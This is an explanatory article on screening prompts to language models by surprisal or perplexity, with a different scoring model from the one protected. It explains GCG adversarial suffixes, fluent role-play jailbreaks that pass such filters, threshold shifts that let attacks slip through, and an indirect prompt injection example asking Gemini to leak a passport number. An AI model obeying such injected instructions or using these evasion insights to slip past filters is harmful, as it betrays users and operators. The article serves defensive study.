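# Screening prompts with a different model from the one being protected

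## How surprisal screening works, and how the two models can differ

Surprisal screening filters prompts sent to a large language model. Before the model answers, a program measures how improbable the prompt is as text. If the score exceeds a set limit, the program blocks the prompt or sends it on for closer inspection. Researchers proposed the method in 2023 to catch automated attacks that left strings of near-nonsense in prompts. It is still used, and NVIDIA includes a version in NeMo Guardrails, its library of filters for chatbots. The program needs a language model to compute the score, and often uses a different one from the model that will answer. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the NeMo filter uses GPT-2-large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, regardless of which chatbot it protects.

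### From tokens to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are mostly short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The rule that cuts text into tokens is the model's tokenizer. At every position the model spreads its probability over all the tokens it knows, as candidates for the next place in the text. The surprisal of the token that actually stands there is the negative logarithm of its probability:

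$$s_i = -\log Q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Q is the scoring model. Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in ten thousand has a surprisal of 9.2 nats.

The simplest score for a prompt of n tokens is the average:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x)=e^{L(x)}$$

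L is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity, following the standard definition in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A limit on either quantity also limits the other, so NVIDIA's default perplexity limit of 1,845.65 is the same as a log-perplexity limit of 7.52.

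The same model can give different perplexities for the same text, depending on how the text is split. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a program has to split anything longer. On a standard test text, Hugging Face got a perplexity of 19.44 from GPT-2-large with separate blocks and 16.44 with blocks that overlapped by half, which gave most tokens more context. A screening limit therefore depends on both the model and the procedure used to calculate perplexity.

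Averaging also dilutes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a request of 180 tokens averages 3 nats and a 20-token string of nonsense at its end averages 9. The whole prompt averages 3.6, which is unremarkable. Windowed perplexity deals with this by scoring short stretches of w tokens and keeping the highest:

$$W(x)=\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i\in \text{window } j}s_i$$

This is the logarithmic form, and its exponential is the windowed perplexity. With w = 10 and windows that line up with the nonsense, the same prompt scores 9. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tried windows from 20 tokens down to a single one, where the score is the surprisal of the most surprising token in the prompt. Ordinary prompts can also contain a surprising stretch, such as a surname or a line of code, and long prompts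 have more chances to contain one. A windowed screen therefore needs a higher limit than a whole-prompt screen for the same rate of false alarms.

The limit, or cut-off, turns a score into a decision. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary prompts above it, and the miss rate is the share of attacks at or below it:

$$F(c)=\Pr[S(\text{ordinary})>c],\qquad M(c)=\Pr[S(\text{attack})\le c]$$

An operator can set the cut-off score by fixing the false-alarm rate at, say, 1%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead used the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests that carried no attack string, so that none of those requests tripped the filter. NVIDIA's default cut-off is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 attack prompts, which catches 49 of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04% on NVIDIA's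 own sample of other prompts. Each of these cut-offs is based on one scoring model's scores and may not suit another scoring model.

To compare scorers without choosing a cut-off, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr[S(\text{attack})>S(\text{ordinary})]$$

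(with ties counting half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why early attacks read as gibberish

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that is added to the end of a request to make a model comply where it would otherwise refuse. The best-known early search program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, starts from filler text and swaps tokens in and out, looking for changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The search doesn't optimize for readability. Useful tokens can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, and senseless strings of twenty tokens vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the result is usually senseless. Jain and colleagues, whose suffixes were 20 tokens long after 500 steps of search, also observed that an unconstrained search typically produces gibberish, which has high perplexity.

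The screen therefore detects a by-product of the search rather than the intent behind a prompt. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that jailbreaks people wrote in plain sentences had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts. Several of the later automated attacks that Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected, including AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, are designed to produce fluent text as well as compliance, which makes them harder to detect by surprisal. A detection rate from 2023 may therefore not hold for newer attacks, whichever model does the scoring.

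### Three roles and three mismatches

A test of such a screen involves up to three language models. The source model is the one the attacker's search ran on. The scoring model computes surprisal. The protected model is the deployed one, which answers any prompt that passes the screen.

Alon and Kamfonas used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, as the source model and GPT-2 as the scoring model. They had no specific protected model, because they classed a prompt as an attack by its purpose, whether or not it would have got past a given chatbot's defenses. Jain and colleagues used matched scoring, in which each of five chat models scored the prompts addressed to it. Their search had run on two of the five, Vicuna and Guanaco, so each of those two served as source, scoring and protected model.

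The scoring model and the protected model can differ in size. A model with more parameters generally predicts text better, so it gives the same prompt a lower surprisal.

The two models can use different tokenizers. The Pythia models, an open research family, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen models have roughly 152,000. A word that is one token to one model may be three to another, so an average per token divides by a different number of tokens for each model. This complication is large enough to need separate treatment.

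The remaining difference between the models is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Two models with the same size and tokenizer can still assign different probabilities because one was trained further on conversations. Context can also change the probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that a model's uncertainty at each token depends on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before the user's words. A protected model that scores its own input has those instructions in its context, while a separate scorer usually receives only the user's prompt.

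Operators who screen with a different model usually do so out of necessity. Scoring a prompt with the protected model requires that model's probability for every token in the prompt, and many operators can reach the model only through a company's interface, which may not return those probabilities. The chat interface that OpenAI documents has an option to return log probabilities "of the output tokens", meaning the tokens the model writes. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the corresponding settings as ignored in the interface it offers to developers who come from OpenAI's software. The obstacle mostly affects businesses that rent a model. The company that trained the model can compute the prompt probabilities itself, and so can people who run an open model on their own machines. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, for instance, shows a request for prompt probabilities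 through an extension from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

The other reason is cost, since a small scorer is far cheaper to run than a large model. But if the large model is going to read the prompt anyway, it can produce the surprisals with very little extra computation. The small scorer therefore saves money only when the operator wants to stop a prompt before the large model processes it.

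### What a mean surprisal is made of

Intuition suggests that the protected model should make the best scorer, because its behavior is what the attack is meant to change. The mathematics gives that intuition little support. Let P be the distribution from which some kind of text comes, such as ordinary prompts or the output of one attack program. For any text x that P can produce,

$$-\log Q(x) = -\log P(x) + \log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

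since the two terms in log P(x) cancel. Averaging both sides over texts from P gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

H(P) is the entropy of P, the unpredictability that would remain even for a reader who knew exactly how such text arises. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the extra surprisal that results from Q's errors in predicting such text. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q matches P. If all the texts have the same number of tokens, dividing both sides by that number gives the same identity for mean log-perplexity. The identity does not hold exactly for windowed scores, because they take the maximum over windows instead of the average.

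Write A for attacks and B for ordinary prompts. The gap between their mean scores is

$$\big[H(A)-H(B)\big]+\big[D(A\,\|\,Q)-D(B\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

The scoring model appears only in the second bracket. The source model also affects the result because it shaped A. The protected model does not appear in the expression, though it determines which attacks matter, since an attack that fails against it does no harm. Using a different model as the scorer therefore does not by itself make screening worse. Screening depends on how much worse the scorer predicts attacks than ordinary prompts.

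The identity is a textbook result. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used it to explain why image models trained on varied photographs had assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs like those in their training set. The house numbers are simpler, so their entropy is presumably lower, and low entropy can outweigh a large divergence. Similarly, a predictable string of text has low perplexity however odd it is. GCG starts with a filler of twenty exclamation marks, an unusual way to end a request, yet Alon and Kamfonas found low perplexity for prompts that still contained it. However, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports a test in which an image model had to tell noise of varying strength from real images, and differences in entropy alone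 could not explain how detection changed.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpreted a model's training loss, which is its mean surprisal, as the entropy of the text plus a divergence that depends on the scorer and shrinks as models grow. They could not yet estimate the entropy of natural language. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted it at about 0.32 nats per byte of recent web text, with a plausible range from 0.26 to 0.33. On the same passages, Qwen2.5-72B had a mean surprisal of 0.40 nats per byte, and their figures imply about 0.56 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is from the same family and less than a hundredth of the size.

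So roughly half or more of the small model's score is entropy, which would be part of the score from a model of any size. The rest still matters when setting a cut-off. The Qwen tokenizer averaged 4.8 bytes per token on those passages, so the two models differ by nearly 0.8 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 15 for the small model and about 7 for the larger one. These figures come from general text predictors on web pages, and chat models may differ by another amount on prompts.

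The corresponding figure for attacks is harder to guess. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much models of equal size disagree when they differ only in the random start of their training. The models disagreed more on specialized material, such as chess games and formal proofs, than on web text. The study did not test attack strings, but if they follow the same pattern, scorers will differ most on the prompts a screen is meant to catch.

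### Threshold shift and loss of separation

A change of scorer can move the scores of ordinary prompts and attacks together, or it can change how well the scores tell them apart. Let ordinary prompts have mean score μ_B and spread (standard deviation) σ_B, let attacks have μ_A and σ_A, and suppose both follow normal distributions. For a 1% false-alarm rate the cut-off is

$$c=\mu_B+2.33\,\sigma_B$$

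and the miss rate at that cut-off is

$$M=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33\,\sigma_B-(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\sigma_A}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the last expression the two means occur only as a difference. Add five nats to every score and the cut-off rises by five, with exactly the same misses. Detection depends on the gap between attacks and ordinary text relative to their spread, and the level of either is irrelevant once the cut-off has followed it.

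The following figures are invented for illustration. Scorers 1 and 2 score the same prompts, in log-perplexity.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, mean (spread) | 4.0 (0.8) | 3.2 (0.6) |
| Attacks, mean (spread) | 7.0 (0.8) | 6.4 (0.9) |
| Cut-off for 1% false alarms | 5.86 | 4.60 |
| Misses at its own cut-off | about 8% | about 2% |
| Misses at the other scorer's cut-off | about 0.1% | about 27% |
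| False alarms at the other scorer's cut-off | about 23% | about 5 in a million |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Scorer 2 is the better detector. Its gap is wider (3.2 against 3.0), its ordinary prompts are more tightly bunched, and at its own cut-off it misses about a quarter as many attacks as scorer 1. But if an operator replaced scorer 1 with scorer 2 and kept the old cut-off of 5.86, the share of attacks missed would rise from about 8% to about 27%. This is a threshold shift, which means the scorer still ranks prompts just as well but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

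The shift is also easy to overlook, because false alarms nearly disappear at the old cut-off. Users don't complain, and the screen seems to have improved. A shift in the opposite direction would be noticed within the hour, since scorer 1 with a cut-off of 4.60 flags nearly a quarter of ordinary prompts. Larger models tend to give lower surprisal, so upgrading an old scorer without changing the cut-off is likely to cause the shift that is harder to notice.

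Scorer 3, also invented, gives ordinary prompts 4.0 (0.8), as scorer 1 does, but gives attacks only 5.5 (0.8). Its cut-off for 1% false alarms is again 5.86, so there is no shift, but it misses about 67% of attacks. Lowering the cut-off to 4.36 would bring misses back to 8%, but would also flag a third of ordinary prompts. Scorer 3 shows loss of separation, because its AUROC falls to 0.91 and no cut-off can match scorer 1's performance.

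Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and the assumption is least safe in the far tail, where a 1% cut-off lies. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a weaker guarantee that does not need this assumption. They use Chebyshev's inequality to show that if two groups' mean scores differ by g and their variances add up to v, a random draw from the group with the higher mean exceeds an independent draw from the other with probability at least 1 − v/g². They used this to explain why a detector that gives the wrong group the higher mean score fails on most inputs and not merely on average, but the bound applies equally when the right group has the higher mean. Whatever the shape of the distributions, it implies an AUROC of at least 0.86 for scorer 1 and 0.89 for scorer 2.

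AUROC does not use a cut-off, so a threshold shift does not affect it. It also averages over many false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Scorers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.002 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one misses more than three times as many attacks as the other. A published AUROC for a stand-in scorer is therefore good evidence about separation in general but weak evidence about a particular deployment.

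The two faults also require different data. An operator can correct a threshold shift without attack prompts, by running a large sample of ordinary prompts through the new scorer and setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The operator can't detect a loss of separation from such a sample, because scorers 1 and 3 give ordinary prompts identical scores. Detecting it requires attack prompts, preferably from several search programs, scored by both models.

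## GPT-2 as the screen for attacks built on a larger model

Alon and Kamfonas ran the first full test of a screen whose scoring model was small, old and unrelated to the model under attack. They scored prompts with GPT-2, which was then four years old, and built the attacks on Vicuna-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They do not say which of GPT-2's four sizes they used, but the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters. Because they tested no other scorer, their study can show whether a mismatched scorer works, but not whether a matched one would have worked better. Jain and colleagues tested matched scoring in the same year, on other prompts.

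### Attacks from Vicuna, scores from GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas ran the GCG search on Vicuna-7B to get 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on a data-center graphics processor. Their set has 1,407 machine-made prompts, or 21 per request, and the extra one is probably the request with the starting filler of exclamation marks. They disregarded the filler prompts, which did not work as attacks. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven public sources. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts come from one collection of training instructions. The others include reading-comprehension passages, science and logic problems, requests about Python code and nearly 7,000 messages from GPT-4 conversations.

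Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, and every one with a real suffix scored above 200. The search for suffixes did not use GPT-2, so tuning to GPT-2 cannot explain these scores.

However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They used half of the attacks and 70% of the ordinary prompts for training, and split the rest between choosing a cut-off and running the final test.

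They compared the screens by F2, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the screen flags:

$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{4\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. The second form shows that one missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas chose this weighting because they considered a missed threat worse than a rejected ordinary prompt.

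| Screen | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single cut-off was 997, so 1,000 is about as well as perplexity alone could do on this measure.

An operator needs to know the false-alarm rate. F2 doesn't show it, but it can be calculated from the published figures. The test set contained 359 machine-made attacks with real suffixes and 23 human-written jailbreaks. The classifier caught 355 of the machine-made attacks and none of the human-written ones. (The study's text attributes every miss to human-written prompts, but its results table also lists the four machine-made misses.) Given these counts, the classifier's two scores are consistent only with exactly one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.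 If no human-written jailbreak crossed either of the simple cut-offs, the same arithmetic gives about 250 false alarms (1%) at the cut-off of 400 and between 20 and 80 (0.1% to 0.3%) at 1,000.

Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a filter using perplexity alone risks a high false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, even a 0.2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every attack.

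Length helped distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts with very high perplexity. An attack is a complete request followed by a long suffix, so it is never very short, but many of those ordinary prompts were. A long prompt that also has high perplexity is nearly always an attack.

But the classifier has also learned how long a GCG prompt is when the request is about a sentence long, which is specific to this set of attacks. The same suffix after a page of ordinary text would produce a longer prompt with a much lower average perplexity. The study did not test such prompts, so the near-perfect score may not hold for them. NVIDIA's filter for suffix attacks gets a similar benefit from a fixed rule, examining only prompts of more than 20 words. It also scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately, so a long request does not dilute the suffix.

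### Which high scores come from GPT-2 itself

Among ordinary prompts, single words and short phrases tended to have high perplexity, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity score, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts only with GPT-2, so they could not tell which of these problems another model would share.

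The trouble with short phrases is probably general. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2-large. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages scored lower. In one example, a short sentence about the emperor Nero scored 188 alone. The sentence before it scored 77, and the two together scored 61, which implies that the short sentence scored only about 40 when it followed the other. Even a perfect predictor would be unsure about the opening words of a text, so a better scorer can remove only part of this effect. Deleting the last punctuation mark also raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and people often leave that mark out of chat messages.

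NVIDIA warns that its GPT-2-large filter produces significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text, and says it is meant for English only. GPT-2's training is a likely cause. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 on about eight million web pages linked by Reddit users, after filtering out non-English pages. According to a summary of the paper, only about 10 megabytes of the remaining 40 gigabytes of text was French. GPT-2 therefore predicts French badly even when the text is not an attack.

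A newer scorer trained on many languages and on code should therefore give fewer false alarms on such prompts. A larger GPT-2 would help less, since all four sizes were trained on the same web pages. Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity per word of 75 with the smallest GPT-2 and 42 with the largest on one collection of English sentences in shuffled order. The difference, about 0.6 nats, is small compared with the several nats that separate gibberish from prose. Neither Alon and Kamfonas nor NVIDIA reports testing a multilingual scorer on the same prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

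The filler prompts all score below 18 because they are repetitive, and any competent language model should score them low too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage twelve times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8.

### A label for every token

A single score for a whole prompt doesn't show which part of it is unusual. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) still uses GPT-2 as the scorer, in its smallest version (124 million parameters), but uses the surprisals to label each token. The label c_i is 0 if token i is ordinary text and 1 if it is part of an attack. The detector finds the labels in three steps.

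1. GPT-2 computes the surprisal s_i of each token. This is the cost of labeling the token ordinary.
2. The cost of labeling a token as part of an attack is the same for all tokens. It is log K, the surprisal of a token drawn at random from K printable ones, plus an adjustment μ for how common the operator expects attacks to be.
3. Each change of label between neighboring tokens costs a further λ. The detector then chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

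$$\min_{c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\,s_i+c_i(\log K+\mu)\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that log K + μ is 8 nats and λ is 20. A rare surname in the middle of a sentence has a surprisal of 14 nats. Labeling it as an attack lowers the total penalty by 6 nats, but the two label changes add 40, so the detector labels it as ordinary. A 20-token suffix averages 10 nats per token. Labeling the whole suffix as an attack lowers the penalty by 40 nats, and the single label change adds only 20, so the detector flags it.

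If λ is zero, the detector classifies each token on its own. If λ is very large, it gives the whole prompt one label, which amounts to setting a threshold on ordinary perplexity. At values in between, the length of the suspicious stretch can vary with the prompt, whereas windowed perplexity fixes that length in advance. Hu and colleagues exclude the first token because it has no context and often caused false alarms.

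The random draw in step 2 is a crude model of what GCG produces, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. But it lets the detector work without training on attacks or any information about the source model or the search program. Someone still has to choose λ and μ.

Hu and colleagues also built a version that calculates probabilities. It gives each possible labeling of the tokens a probability, which is lower when the labeling has a higher penalty. Adding up the probabilities of the relevant labelings gives the probability that a particular token belongs to an attack, and the probability that the prompt contains an attack at all. For one request, the calculated probability that no attack was present was 0.99997 without a GCG suffix and about 10⁻²⁷ with one. These figures depend on the crude model in step 2, so they are not real error rates. After GPT-2 has scored the tokens, both versions take time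 proportional to the length of the prompt. The smallest GPT-2 runs on an ordinary processor with less than a gigabyte of memory.

The test used 107 harmful requests with GCG strings attached and 107 without. The detector classified all 214 correctly with GPT-2 small as the scorer. Hu and colleagues got the same result when they replaced GPT-2 small with each of three larger GPT-2 models and four versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

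Every scorer was perfect on this test, so it cannot rank them. It also contained none of the kinds of prompts that had caused Alon and Kamfonas trouble, since the 107 prompts without attack strings were plain English requests. Even for plain English requests, with zero false alarms in 107 prompts, the true rate could still be nearly 3% (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high for most services.

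The scorers differed in how precisely they located the suffix. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between the flagged tokens and the true suffix, as a share of all tokens in either. After tuning, the overlap was 95.4% with the smallest GPT-2, 95.2% with the largest, and between 99.7% and 99.9% with the Llama 2 models. They attribute Llama 2's advantage to the better comprehension of larger models. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a twelvefold increase within the GPT-2 family brought no gain. Llama 2 also differs from GPT-2 in its training text and tokenizer. Hu and colleagues do not name the model they used to search for the suffix. If it belonged to the Llama family, as Vicuna does, Llama 2 would split the suffix into the same tokens as that model, which would make the edges of the suffix easier to find. Chat fine-tuning made almost no difference, as the chat and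 plain versions of Llama 2 were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

Tuning the settings improved the overlap more than changing the scorer did. Hu and colleagues searched for the best λ and μ for each model separately, and the chosen λ ranged from 6.3 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to 20 for one of the GPT-2 models. With the default settings, the overlap for GPT-2 small was only 87.9%. Tuning the settings raised it by 7.5 points, while switching from GPT-2 to Llama 2, both with tuned settings, added about 4.5. The paper doesn't mention using separate data for the tuning, so the tuned figures may be somewhat too high. An operator who changes the scorer should expect to retune the settings.

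Hu and colleagues presented the method again at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, and their poster still gives GPT-2 small as an example of a sufficient scorer. The evidence supports this for gibberish suffixes, at least for catching attacks.

### Jailbreaks in plain prose

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's test set. It had trained on about 40 others from the same collection, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the misses. Neither perplexity nor length, which helped detect suffixes, distinguishes these prompts from ordinary ones. The sample is small, but it rules out, at 95% confidence, a detection rate much above 12% for prompts of this kind.

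Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, report the same failure on a larger scale. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, many of them role-play scripts, and tried them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters behind several defenses. One defense was a perplexity filter that scored ten-token windows, tested at five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Three quarters of the successes were against IBM's Granite 4.1.

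The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only 100 prompts, each counted for six protected models and five thresholds. The protected model does not affect a prompt's perplexity unless it also does the scoring, and a prompt that passes the lowest threshold will pass the others. With a single scorer, the result is therefore zero detections in 100 prompts. Pratap and colleagues also define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so the filter was almost certain to detect nothing. Alon and Kamfonas used only 23 prompts, but these came from a collection that nobody had selected for low perplexity.

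The audit does not name the model that computed the scores, calling it only a "reference model". It also does not explain what happened to 803 records that "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without crossing a threshold. It concludes that no threshold could restore detection without discarding most ordinary traffic, because the attacks score below the average for ordinary prompts. That may well be right, but Pratap and colleagues publish no scores for ordinary prompts that would let a reader check it.

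Another scorer would probably not have caught these prompts, because it would have to predict them much less accurately than ordinary ones. A role-play script in good English is about as predictable as other fiction. A better general model predicts both more accurately, and there is no particular reason to expect it to do worse on the script. A recent scorer may even have been trained on famous jailbreaks, since people post them on Reddit and GitHub, and it would then predict them better than a new ordinary prompt.

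The available test of a newer scorer weakly supports the same conclusion. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports perplexity scores from Qwen2.5-7B for gibberish from GCG and for fluent attacks from three other programs. After the fifth of prompts with the highest perplexity were removed, 213 GCG prompts remained, compared with at least 1,038 from each of the other programs. Nearly all the removed prompts were gibberish, which shows that Qwen2.5-7B gives fluent attacks lower perplexity than gibberish. But the pool contained only attacks, so the test doesn't show how fluent attacks would rank against ordinary prompts.

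A scorer trained on a narrower range of text might do better. If a bank fine-tuned a small model on its customers' questions, that model could well assign a low probability to a story about plane-crash survivors. None of these studies tried this. It would help little with a general chatbot, because ordinary users write fiction too.

A different use of the same scores has helped somewhat. A second rule in NVIDIA's library divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which indicate long, fluent text. With GPT-2-large as the scorer, the rule catches 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of the other prompts. When NVIDIA inspected the false alarms, it found some mislabeled examples and many prompts that resembled an operator's standing instructions. Such instructions are also long and well written, so the rule cannot distinguish them from jailbreaks.

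*SCI-Defense* (2026) protects search systems in which a language model ranks the results. It uses GPT-2 small, applied to windows of ten tokens, to catch optimized gibberish, and a separate judge to detect text written to persuade the ranking model.

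## Models that screen their own prompts

Jain and colleagues had five open chat models score their own prompts. The models caught nearly every gibberish suffix, but so did Alon and Kamfonas's GPT-2 screen, which left little room for self-screening to do better. The false-alarm rate of self-screening varied widely from model to model.

### Five chat models and one search

Jain and colleagues used the GCG suffixes against Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the models on which the search had run, and against Falcon-7B-Instruct, ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B-Chat. Each model scored its own prompts both whole and in windows of 10 tokens.

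Each model m had its own cut-off, the highest score it gave to any request in AdvBench, a collection of about 500 plain harmful requests:

$$c_m=\max_{x\,\in\,\text{AdvBench}} S_m(x)$$

For the windowed filter, S is the score of the most surprising window. The same rule gives a different number for each model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so a single number would make little sense.

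To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 ordinary instructions for chat models.

| Model scoring its own prompts | Suffix search ran on it | Attacks that passed (whole prompt / windowed) | False alarms, whole prompt | False alarms, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | yes | 0% / 0% | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Guanaco-7B | yes | 0% / 0% | 5.71% | 16.15% |
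| Falcon-7B-Instruct | no | 0% / 0% | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| ChatGLM-6B | no | 1% / 0% | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | no | 0% / 0% | 7.58% | 7.08% |

At most 1% of the attacks passed either filter on any model. The suffixes barely worked on the three models not used in the search. ChatGLM complied with 4% of the attack prompts and MPT with 12%. Falcon complied with 70%, but it also complied with 78% of harmful requests that had no suffix. All three still assigned the suffixes very low probability, so a model can detect a suffix without being vulnerable to it.

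This also makes the experiment informative about mismatched scoring. If MPT had screened prompts for Vicuna, it would have given them the same scores and stopped the same attacks, assuming that each model scored the bare prompt without its own chat formatting. The five rows of the table therefore compare five scorers, all of which were nearly perfect on these attacks. But the search that produced the attacks was not designed to avoid the filter, and an attacker who knows about the filter can do better.

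### Why the false alarms differ

The windowed filter passed 83.85% of ordinary prompts on Guanaco and 97.52% on ChatGLM. That is 130 false alarms against 20 on the same 805 prompts, a difference far too large to be chance. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, cites their study but calls perplexity filters appealing for their low false-positive rate, a description the study's figures don't support.

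The way the cut-offs were set is an obvious suspect, since a single odd request out of 500 determines each one. But bad luck with that one request can't explain rates this high. If harmful requests and ordinary instructions had the same distribution of scores, a new prompt would exceed the highest of N earlier ones with probability

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is about 0.2% for N = 500. The lowest rate in the table is more than ten times that. So the two collections must differ in kind. AdvBench requests are mostly single sentences in plain English that ask for instructions or a piece of writing. Ordinary instructions are more varied, and some contain code, lists or unusual names. The most surprising request in a uniform collection can easily score lower than many prompts in a varied one.

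This explains why the false-alarm rates are high in general, but not why they differ between models. The models rank differently under the two filters. Guanaco is in the middle for whole prompts but has the most false alarms with windows. This counts against the explanation that some models are simply worse at predicting ordinary instructions, because those models should then do badly with both filters.

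Vicuna and Guanaco are the most comparable pair, because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and share its tokenizer. On whole prompts, Vicuna raised 89 false alarms and Guanaco raised 46. With windows, Vicuna raised 119 and Guanaco raised 130. A cut-off that depends on one request could easily cause this reversal, but a general difference in ability could not.

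Some evidence suggests that the threshold rule isn't the full explanation. With windows, the two LLaMA-based models have similar false-alarm rates, both at least twice as high as any other model's. A shared tokenizer or shared training text seems a more likely cause than two unlucky cut-offs. The threshold rule probably still explains much of the result, but Jain and colleagues publish neither the cut-offs nor the scores, so nobody can work out how much. A better test would set every model's cut-off at a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and compare how many attacks each model misses.

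The false-alarm rates were probably also higher than necessary. Nearly all the attacks scored above the cut-offs, so the cut-offs might have been set higher. In Alon and Kamfonas's test, GPT-2 with a perplexity limit of 400 flagged only about 1% of ordinary prompts. That test used different prompts and a different method of choosing the limit, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 is the better scorer.

### A perplexity filter for Gemini

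Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on a different kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. When Gemini models read a user's e-mail, a message from a stranger may contain hidden instructions, such as an order to send the user's passport number to an outside address. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the filter only to the retrieved e-mail, the part of the prompt that an attacker controls.

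They do not say outright which model did the scoring, but each Gemini version probably scored its own input. They report results separately for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their remark about cost assumes that the serving model computes the perplexity. They specify a separate model for two of the other defenses they tested, but not for this one.

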